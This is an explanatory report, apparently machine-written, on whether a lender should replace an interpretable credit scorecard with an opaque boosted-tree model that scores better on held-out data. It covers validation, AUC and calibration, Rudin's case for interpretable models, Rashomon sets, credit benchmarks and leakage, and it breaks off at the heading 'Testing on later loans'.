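# When to deploy a predictor that validates better but cannot be explained

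## Predictors, held-out tests and what it means to explain a model

A predictive model, or predictor, is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. Lenders use predictors to estimate whether an applicant will repay, insurers to estimate future claims, and hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse. For a long time, lenders' models were short enough to print on one page. Machine learning, in which a computer fits the rule to past records, also produces models with many thousands of parts. Some of these do better on test data than one-page models, but nobody can follow how they reach a given estimate. An institution with one model of each kind has to decide how much the better test result is worth.

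More institutions now face that decision. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that European banks' uses of AI, including credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. Ten of the 13 banks that took part in workshops with the European Central Bank's supervisory arm (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025) used AI for credit scoring, though the sample is small and perhaps not typical.

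### Training and held-out testing

To build a credit model, a developer starts with old loans whose outcomes are known. Each loan supplies facts from the day of application (income, debts, late payments) and a record of whether the borrower later defaulted. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its estimates fit those outcomes as closely as possible. But a close fit on these loans proves little. A model with enough adjustable parts can overfit, meaning that it in effect memorises the borrowers, including their chance details, and then does badly on new applicants.

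The usual safeguard is to set aside some of the loans, say one in five, before training and then test the finished model on them. The model's accuracy on those loans is its held-out accuracy. The *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), recommends that insurers use the same check, which it calls out-of-sample testing, to detect overfitting.

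The value of a held-out test depends on how the developer picks the loans to set aside. Lipton points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that developers typically split the records at random, so the training and test cases come from the same distribution. A random split will catch overfitting, but it cannot show what happens when next year's borrowers differ from last year's. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, also mentions out-of-time testing, where the developer trains on earlier loans and tests on later ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), asks more broadly for test sets that represent the conditions in which people will use the system.

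Data scientists usually use "validation" to mean a score on held-out data, which is the sense in which one model "validates better" than another. Banks use the word for a wider review, which in the Federal Reserve guidance covers the model's design, reliability and limitations as well as its results. A model can therefore score better on held-out data and still fail a bank's review.

### AUC and calibration

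The most common score for a credit model is the AUC, or "area under the curve", named after the graph statisticians use to calculate it. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one.

| Borrower | Estimated chance of default | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | repaid |
| B | 4% | repaid |
| C | 8% | defaulted |
| D | 10% | repaid |
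| E | 20% | defaulted |

Two defaulters and three repayers make six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. E ranks above all three repayers, which gives three correct pairs. C ranks above A and B but below D, which gives two more. With five of the six pairs correct, the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would reach 1.

AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving all five predicted risks would leave it at 0.83. It does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model gives ten borrowers a 10% chance of default and ten others a 30% chance, and one of the first ten and three of the other ten default. The model is well calibrated on these twenty. A rival that gives the same people 20% and 60% ranks them in the same order and so has the same AUC (0.66, counting a tie as half a correct pair),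 but it predicts eight defaults when only four occurred. A model that gave all twenty borrowers 20% would predict the total exactly but would be useless for choosing among them, with an AUC of 0.5. Real checks of calibration need far more than ten loans in a group, since one default more or less among ten moves the observed rate by ten percentage points.

The right measure depends on the use. A lender that approves a fixed number of applicants needs to rank them accurately, especially near the cut-off. AUC counts pairs across the whole ranking, including those in which the lender would approve both people or refuse both, so it can rise without changing many decisions. A lender that sets interest rates by risk, or puts money aside against losses, also needs calibration.

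### Scorecards and boosted trees

A scorecard adds up points for each of a few characteristics and has long been the standard form in credit. Lipton describes the version that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, set out in a technical report. It sorts each input (average age of accounts, debt ratio, number of late payments, number of accounts in good standing) into bins and fits a logistic regression, which FICO justified partly by its interpretability. The regression gives each bin a weight and adds up the weights that apply to the applicant. If the sum is s, the estimated probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Lenders then usually rescale the weights into whole points and reverse the sign so that a high score means low risk. An applicant might get 40 points for having no late payments, or 5 for having three, whatever else is in their file.

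A boosted-tree model makes its estimate by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt ratio is above 40% and, if so, whether the oldest account is less than two years old. Each path through the questions ends in a number. Boosting starts with one small tree, fits a second tree to the first one's errors, and adds a fraction of the second tree's output to the first's. It then repeats the process for hundreds of rounds, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain.

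Anyone can read one of these trees. But late payments may appear in two hundred of them, each time combined with other questions, so they no longer have a fixed number of points, and their effect depends on the rest of the file. If boosted trees predict better than a scorecard, this dependence is a large part of the reason, and it is also why people cannot trace the result. IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* describes models like XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, as the go-to tools in credit scoring and as hard to interpret.

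### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender, whose figures stay the same throughout, receives 100,000 applications a year for loans of 10,000 dollars and approves the 60,000 with the best scores. Each default costs it 6,000 dollars. It has a scorecard, and its developers have built boosted trees as a possible replacement. On held-out loans, the default rate among those approved is 5.0% with the scorecard and 4.6% with the boosted trees.

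| | Scorecard | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among approved | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Defaults a year | 3,000 | 2,760 |
| Cost of defaults a year | $18.00 million | $16.56 million |

The difference is 240 defaults, or 1.44 million dollars, a year. That is 8% of what the lender now loses to defaults, and 24 dollars for each loan it makes. The change would also affect who gets a loan. Both models approve 60,000 people, so defaults can fall by 240 only if at least 240 applicants whom the scorecard would have approved lose their places to others. The actual number would probably be much larger, since many swaps would replace one good borrower with another.

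The 4.6% may not be reason enough to switch. It was measured on old loans, and the arithmetic applies it unchanged to next year's. The arithmetic also leaves out what the lender would have to spend to approve, monitor and defend a model that its own staff cannot interpret.

### Three things called "explaining"

Someone who asks for an explanation of the model after the lender refuses an applicant may want to read the model itself. Lipton calls this transparency and distinguishes several degrees of it. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every step from the inputs and the model's parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A looser sense requires only that each input and each weight have a plain meaning. The training method can also be transparent. For a linear model, for example, mathematicians can prove that training settles on a single solution.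 The lender's scorecard does well in all these senses, but its boosted trees fall far short of the strictest one.

They could instead want a description of how the model behaves. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates this from transparency, which concerns a model's internal functioning. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second method that somebody applies after building the model. Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, did this for a model of mortgage defaults. Their method ignores the model's inner workings. It changes the inputs, records what happens to the output, and divides the influence among the inputs with Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint result. SHAP and LIME are the best-known tools of this type. The lender could run one on its boosted trees without anyone understanding how the trees work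 internally.

Finally, they may want to know why the pattern holds in the world, that is, why people with short credit histories default more often. Neither reading a model nor describing its behaviour explains this. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which argues for using interpretable models instead, warns that "explanation" in machine learning refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Even a perfectly readable weight can mislead on this point. In one of Lipton's examples, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. In another, a borrower can raise their credit score by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay.

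So the lender already lacks a causal account of default. If it switched, it would lose the chance for someone to read through the scorecard, notice a weight that looks wrong, and find out why.

### Complexity, secrecy and opacity

Complexity and opacity are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with a great many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A scorecard with two thousand lines would also be opaque, even though it only involves addition. But a model too large to understand as a whole can still make individual decisions that are easy to follow. A decision tree may have thousands of branches while any one applicant passes through only ten questions, which a clerk can check by hand.

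Rudin notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. An ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability (2025) has separate terms for the two conditions. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a "closed box", while an "opaque box" has no form that people could understand, even if they had full access. The specification accepts "black box" as a synonym for both, which helps to explain why arguments about black boxes are so often confused.

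The difference matters because the remedies differ. If a vendor sells a ten-line scorecard but keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem, and a buyer can try to get it through the contract. A bank that builds its own boosted trees, as the invented lender does, can already inspect every split, so disclosure adds nothing.

### How official bodies use the words

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, reports that there is no commonly agreed definition of explainability and compares several. US regulators define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, has also defined it as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand the process and its results. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority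 defines it as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD says the people affected should get easily understood information on how the system reached its result. A model could meet the Comptroller's definition but not the OECD's, because a bank's quantitative staff can understand much that its customers cannot.

"Interpretability" is used even less consistently. NIST uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the output means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that IBM uses the terms nearly the other way round, with "interpretability" referring to the system's inner workings and "explainability" to the reasons for its output. ISO/IEC doesn't distinguish between the two and uses "explainability" for both.

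In this report, an *interpretable model* is one whose own form lets a person trace how the inputs produce the output. An *opaque model* is one that people cannot trace in this way, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a second method produces afterwards. The report uses "explainability" only where a regulator or an author uses the word.

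### Who has a say, and what each needs to know

The lender must satisfy several people before it can switch. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027. It distinguishes the developer who designs a model, the reviewer who checks it, the approver who permits its use and the business unit that relies on it. The reviewer, whom most banks call the validator, must be independent of the developer.

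The developer needs to know where the model goes wrong and what to change. ISO/IEC notes that explanations useful to a developer refer to the system's inner workings and may mean nothing to a loan applicant. The validator, who did not build the model, needs evidence that the 4.6% is real and that the design makes sense, and must be able to challenge the developer's choices.

A regulator wants to know whether the lender is obeying the law and whether it understands its own risks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unlawful discrimination and underpriced risks among the harms that a complex model can conceal. OSFI lets the amount of explanation it requires vary with the model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers. Staff of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England argue in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* for "sufficient interpretability",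 which may depend heavily on the use and on who is asking.

The applicant's question is narrower than any of these. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, describe a customer who wants to know why the rate on their mortgage offer is high and what about them drove the decision. An average over 60,000 loans does not help that customer. ISO/IEC suggests that an explanation for such a person can pick out things they understand and control, even if this makes it less faithful to the system's inner workings. This is risky in lending. If the lender tells a refused applicant to reduce their debts, because debts are easy to understand and possible to change, but the boosted trees' prediction depended on something else, the applicant may spend a year paying off debts and be refused again.

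## Looking for an interpretable model that does as well

The invented lender has compared its boosted trees only with its existing scorecard, which may be a weak baseline. A better interpretable model might close some or all of the gap between default rates of 5.0% and 4.6%, which would give the lender less reason to deploy an opaque one. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that institutions making high-stakes decisions can usually find an interpretable model that does as well, and should have to look for one.

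### The case against opaque models

Rudin argues that on structured data, a model often doesn't have to give up accuracy to be interpretable, although many people in machine learning assume it must. Structured data comes as a table in which each column (age, debts, late payments) means something on its own. When the analyst prepares such data well, she reports, boosted trees and neural networks often do no significantly better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. Adjusting one method's settings can change the score more than switching to another method. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the gaps, because reviewers tend to reject papers that show no improvement and researchers tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with.

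Rudin's argument also depends on how people build models in practice. A benchmark compares algorithms on a fixed dataset, but an analyst on a real project can read a model, notice something odd, correct the data and train again. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, and the most accurate models at the end used only a few meaningful variables.

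She then argues that a post-hoc explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which group they are in. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produces them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never uses race. This objection applies most strongly to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A lender who tells an applicant "you would have qualified with 1,000 dollars less debt" is claiming much less, and the statement can be exactly true.

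Opacity can also hide mistakes. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of the surveys will contain an error (73%, assuming exactly 130 inputs and independent errors). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but some may not know they have to, and they cannot check because the formula is secret.

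Her remaining complaint is about companies that sell models. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but hardly anyone would pay for three rules that fit on a card. The company also loses little when a prediction is wrong, whereas a prisoner may spend years longer in prison. This barely applies to the invented lender, which builds its own model and bears the loss when its borrowers default, though it loses only some business when it wrongly refuses a good borrower.

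Rudin makes two proposals. The stronger would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. She admits that interpretable models take more computation and expertise, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them, but considers the extra effort less of a burden than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. She also allows that some applications may need an opaque model, although she had not found such an application. Neither proposal settles what to do when the best interpretable model is slightly worse, which is probably the most common case.

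### Rashomon sets

There is a mathematical reason to expect accurate simple models to exist. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect after Kurosawa's film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

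Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the loss of model f, a measure of its average error on the training data, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. The analyst chooses the margin ε. If the best model has a loss of 0.200 and ε is 0.005, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class with a loss of 0.205 or less.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove that under certain conditions a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. They assume that a complex class of models contains a simpler class, that every complex model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ, and that the loss is smooth, so models close together have similar losses. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of radius δ around one of its models, the simple model near the centre is also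 in the set, and so is nearly as accurate as the best complex model. If the set has room for ten such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

In their numerical example, 1% of 100,000 complex models are close to the best, and they draw the "simple" models from these 100,000 at random. With 526 draws, there is at least a 99% chance that the best simple model will do nearly as well as the best complex one. If only 0.1% are close to the best, it takes 5,156 draws. The example is artificial, as they acknowledge, because people don't choose simple models at random.

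The guarantee can fail if the Rashomon set is small, if the simple models are clustered in one part of the larger class, away from the good models, or if a small change to a model can sharply increase its loss. Analysts can rarely check these conditions directly. As an easier check, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is more likely to be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

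Noise in the outcomes also makes it more likely that a simple model will do as well as a complex one. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one loses a job, which no model can learn from the files. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that such noise leads analysts to use simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the models come close to the best. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the opposite case, where a complicated formula produces the outcomes without noise. A simple model will then usually lose accuracy. Approximating an opaque model is such a case, because its outputs follow exactly from its inputs. The lender should therefore train a simple model on the defaults themselves, not on the boosted trees' predictions.

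The lender still can't tell from this how large ε can be before it matters. A statistician might reasonably put the lender's two current models in the same Rashomon set, but the difference between them is $1.44 million a year.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models in the same Rashomon set can give different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender retrains its boosted trees with a different random starting point and again gets a default rate of 4.6%. If the two versions have 57,000 approvals in common, each also approves 3,000 people whom the other refuses. The decision for those 6,000 applicants depends on which version the lender keeps, and the held-out results give no reason to prefer either.

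Some models are written differently but make the same predictions, and only differences in predictions affect applicants. For example, one model might use age in years and another age in days, with the weights adjusted to match. Semenova and colleagues therefore have a separate measure that counts models with identical predictions as one.

Interpretable models also have this problem. A small change in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree with the same accuracy. Rudin regards this as an advantage, since an expert can choose the tree that makes the most sense or add requirements without losing accuracy. That is reasonable from the developer's point of view, but an applicant may still ask why the lender chose the one tree that refused them. With readable models, the lender can at least see where two candidates differ and give a reason for its choice, which it can't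 do if the only difference is a random starting point.

### Scorecards and rule lists

The lender can improve its scorecard without giving up the format. Scorecards are usually made by rounding regression weights to whole points, which can reduce accuracy. RiskSLIM, which Rudin helped to develop, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It allows each variable between −10 and 10 points and minimises the logistic loss plus a penalty for each variable with a nonzero score. The problem is computationally hard, but with a moderate number of variables the program can solve it, or nearly solve it, within minutes. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand.

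Another way to build a short scorecard is to construct it with boosting and keep only the points. Georgantas and Richiardi did this on twelve datasets in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026). They report competitive accuracy and, in classification tasks, an average of 60% fewer rules than AutoScore, an existing tool based on regression.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. CORELS, another program from Rudin's group, finds the list that minimises

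(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Using records from Broward County, Florida, the program found a list of three rules in under a minute. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

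COMPAS is not a complex model in the relevant sense, although people often cite this result as evidence against complex models. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret and using 130 inputs did not make it more accurate in Broward County. It does not show whether boosted trees would have done better, although Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

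### Additive models

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The scorecard formula then turns s into a probability. A scorecard is an additive model in which every curve is a set of steps. Since the effect of each input does not depend on the others, a reviewer can print one graph per input and see the whole model.

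Boosting can produce these curves. If every tree in a boosted model splits the data only once, each tree uses a single input, and the trees that use the debt ratio add up to one curve for the debt ratio. The same is true of every other input. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) restricts three popular boosting programs in this way to get simple models of default among 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. An explainable boosting machine also builds a curve for each input. It cycles through the inputs, improving each curve slightly, and can then add a limited number of terms that combine two inputs.

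Those combined terms matter in credit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) explains that boosted trees allow the effect of credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) to vary with payment history and the age of the file. An additive model with a combined term for utilisation and payment history can capture how those two interact, and a reviewer can read the term as a grid. The model would miss a pattern that depends on all three inputs at once, unless the analyst creates a variable for it.

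The developer can also make a curve go in only one direction, so that a worse record never lowers the estimated risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues do this in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) by adding points each time an applicant falls below a threshold and never letting those points be negative. One input is an existing credit rating in which higher is safer. Everyone with a rating starts at −1.094. A rating below 81 adds 0.768, below 76 another 0.595, below 71 another 0.748 and below 64 another 0.782. An applicant with a rating of 73 therefore gets 0.269 and one with a rating of 33 gets 1.799. Developers can put similar constraints on boosted trees, but here anyone can check the result by hand.

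### The FICO challenge

Researchers could test these ideas on credit data in 2018, when FICO released about 10,000 anonymised applications for home equity credit lines, with 23 inputs from credit bureau records. FICO asked for a model that predicted default, with explanations. Default meant being at least 90 days late at some point in the first 24 months, and about half of the borrowers defaulted. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards.

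Chen and colleagues, a team that included Rudin, submitted an additive model instead. They sorted the inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history, built a small scorecard for each group, and combined the ten results in a weighted sum. In their later paper, they compared the model with other methods by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine. They ran the other methods once on the original inputs and once on the binned inputs that their own model used.

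| Model | AUC, original inputs | AUC, binned inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer additive model | not tested | 0.806 |

The 0.006 difference between the additive model and XGBoost is much smaller than the variation between test parts, so the two are best treated as tied. The table also shows how easily a weak comparison can mislead. On the original inputs, XGBoost beats logistic regression by 0.011, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that boosted trees were necessary. Binning the inputs raised logistic regression's score by 0.030 and removed the gap. It also helped XGBoost, which is odd because trees choose their own cut-offs. The XGBoost model on the original inputs had probably overfitted or needed better tuning.

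The additive model received the FICO Recognition Award. First place went to an even simpler entry from IBM researchers, which *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes as two rules with three conditions each. Its accuracy was 72%, against about 74% for the best model. FICO's evaluators showed data scientists the explanations and asked them to predict the model's output. Correct answers made up 70% of an entry's score and speed the other 30%. Such a contest rewards models that people can follow quickly, so winning it is weak evidence of a model's value to a lender. When Chen and colleagues tested the rule-finding algorithm behind the winning entry, they got an accuracy of 71% but an AUC of only 0.62. A rule set sorts applicants into two groups without ranking them within each group, so the invented lender could not use one to pick the best 60,000 out of 100,000.

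The original competition paper, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), attributes the similar scores to the data. Credit bureau staff had in effect done much of the modelling before the contest, so each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on inputs of that kind.

### Benchmarks that favour boosted trees

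Simple models compare less well in broader tests on credit data. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) summarises a well-known 2015 benchmark in which Lessmann and colleagues tried 41 methods on several credit datasets. Methods that combine many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) lists further studies in which XGBoost or similar methods ranked at or near the top.

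The largest recent comparison is by Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, who tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 532,428 loans and had default rates of 6.7% to 40%. These are some of the average results:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 0.764 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 |
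| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.747 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |

CatBoost leads logistic regression by 0.035. This gap does not measure how much performance a lender loses by requiring an interpretable model, because the 33 methods did not include an additive model, an explainable boosting machine or an optimised scorecard. The logistic regression also used numerical inputs without the binning that a credit scorecard would apply, and on the FICO data binning alone added 0.030. XGBoost was only 0.011 ahead of logistic regression and 0.024 behind CatBoost, so the choice between the two boosted-tree methods mattered more than the choice between XGBoost and logistic regression.

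Still, binning may not close the gap everywhere, because the advantage of boosted trees seems to grow with the amount of data. When Baesens and colleagues cut their larger datasets down to 750 loans, CatBoost and logistic regression scored almost the same, 0.677 and 0.673. In another experiment, they took six datasets that each began with at least 30,000 loans and removed defaults to lower the default rate. At a rate of 15%, CatBoost led by 0.770 to 0.716. Its lead shrank as the rate fell, and at 0.25% logistic regression was slightly ahead, by 0.689 to 0.683. Boosted trees need plenty of bad loans to learn from, so a lender with few defaults may gain nothing by using them.

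### Tabular foundation models

The best method in that benchmark, a tabular foundation model, works differently from scorecards and boosted trees. It is a large neural network that its developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables, to predict missing outcomes from the other rows. A lender then gives it a table of old loans with their outcomes and a list of new applicants, and the network predicts the new outcomes in a single pass. The network does not change during this process, and the lender does not tune it.

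TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost by 0.014 on average. Baesens and colleagues estimate a 57% probability that it is better by more than 0.01 and a 43% probability that the two are practically equal. The lead was larger with little data (0.700 against 0.677 at 750 loans) and with rare defaults (0.718 against 0.683 at a default rate of 0.25%). Lenders have usually relied on simple models in these conditions, so TabPFN-3 may compete more with scorecards than with boosted trees.

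TabPFN-3 was poorly calibrated, however. It predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. CatBoost predicted too many, by 1.27 points. Lenders that need probabilities can often correct such an error afterwards.

A tabular foundation model is also harder to inspect than boosted trees. The lender has no model of its own to read, because each prediction depends on the network's earlier training and on the whole table of old loans. Baesens and colleagues ask whether the apparent effect of a variable such as income comes from the lender's borrowers or from patterns the network learned on artificial tables. A validator would want to know this before accepting the model, but there is no established way to find out yet.

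### Models that read transaction histories

All these comparisons start from a table of prepared features. Banks also hold raw records of what each customer earned and spent, and some now train neural networks directly on those records. *CADENCE* (2026) describes such models at Revolut, Visa and Nubank. Visa trained its model on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next transaction.

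Nubank has published the clearest results for credit. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that reads the date, amount and description of hundreds of transactions per customer. The researchers combined it with 291 conventional inputs and trained it on 203 million records. Its AUC for default was 1.25% higher than that of the bank's existing boosted trees, which used the same 291 inputs, and the advantage lasted through six months of later data. In a separate lending task the gain was 2.23%. These gains are relative, and the bank does not disclose the existing model's AUC. If it were 0.75, the gains would be about 0.009 and 0.017.

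Nubank says the first gain is three times what a successful model upgrade normally brings, and it now uses the model for more than 100 million customers. The transactions did not replace the conventional inputs. In a smaller experiment, the transformer alone scored 2.83% below the combined model, while a model using only the conventional inputs scored 0.96% below it. Most of what the network could learn from raw transactions was already in the columns that Nubank's analysts had built by hand.

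Boosted trees with 291 inputs are already opaque, so Braithwaite and colleagues measured the advantage of one opaque model over another. Their experiment does not show what an interpretable model would have scored.

### Where an interpretable rival is likely to succeed

Rudin's claim is best supported when the data have a few dozen meaningful inputs and noisy outcomes. The FICO data fit that description, and so do many bureau-based credit decisions. With hundreds of inputs and hundreds of thousands of loans, the evidence is incomplete. Boosted trees clearly beat plain logistic regression there, but the big benchmarks have left out the interpretable models most likely to match their accuracy. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several studies in which newer interpretable methods lose little or no accuracy.

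The claim is weakest for raw text, images and long sequences. A single pixel or card payment has no fixed meaning, so a scorecard can't sensibly use the raw data until a person or a network has turned it into useful quantities. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound. She points to networks that classify birds about as accurately as ordinary networks do, by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. A person can see which parts the network matched. But another layer of the network calculates how similar two parts are, and nobody can read that layer the way a clerk reads a scorecard.

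Opaque models can still help in the search. Rudin recommends using them to find out what accuracy is possible. If boosted trees do much better than an additive model, the developer can look for the combination of inputs responsible and add it as a new term. Nubank's analysts could similarly look for the spending patterns their transformer had found and try to turn them into named columns. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes another option, in which a lender keeps its scorecard and adds a separate nonlinear correction. The correction may be opaque, but staff can see how much it changes each score.

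For the invented lender, the next step is to build a properly binned scorecard and an additive model with a few combined terms, and to test both on the same held-out loans as the boosted trees. Suppose the additive model gives a default rate of 4.7%. That would mean 2,820 defaults a year, 180 fewer than with the old scorecard and 60 more than with the boosted trees. The boosted trees' advantage would fall from $1.44 million a year to $360,000.

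## Checking that the accuracy advantage is real

The lender's figures of 5.0% and 4.6% come from a single test on old loans. Before it spends money getting an opaque model approved, it should find out whether a more careful test still shows the difference. Several common testing mistakes make a model look better than it is, and some of them inflate the results of boosted trees more than those of a scorecard.

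### Leakage

Leakage means that the data used to build or test a model contain information the lender will not have when it decides on a new application. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it more generally as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of cases, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the list starts from reviews that had already found errors.

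In credit data, leakage typically comes from a column filled in after the loan went bad. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) report in *PaMIR* that many public credit datasets include amounts recovered, principal written off or days in arrears. Their leakage audit excluded three of the twelve public default datasets in the benchmark by Baesens and colleagues. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that on loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, a small decision tree had an AUC of 0.689, but accuracy in the high 90s was possible if the inputs included the total the borrower had paid so far.

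A lender is unlikely to make that mistake with its own records, but it could easily include a field such as "date address last confirmed", which collections staff update when they chase a late payer. Leakage can also occur without such a field. The same borrower may have one loan in the training data and another in the test data, or the developer may choose the inputs using all the loans, including the test loans.

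Complex models can gain more from leakage because they can fit more of the spurious patterns it creates. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil war with published code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

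The lender should therefore check when each value was recorded, rebuild the inputs as they stood on the day of application, and retrain both models without any column whose timing it can't confirm. If most of the accuracy gap disappears, the boosted trees' advantage probably came from leaked data.

### Using the same test loans repeatedly

Developers who look at a test result, change the model and test again are gradually fitting the model to the test loans. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that the error in the measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases if nobody has consulted the test set before. That no longer holds once earlier results influence the next model. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to Kaggle contests, where entrants often scored clearly better on a test set they had used many times than on a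 fresh one.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that a large study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the public scores also predicted the final rankings very well. Accuracy fell by up to 15% on new test sets built for two widely used image collections, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images.

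The lender has more reason for concern because it is trying to detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points, and choosing the best-scoring of many versions can produce much of that difference by chance. The usual precaution, which takes little effort, is for the validator to keep one set of loans that the developers never see and use it once, at the end.

### Testing on later loans

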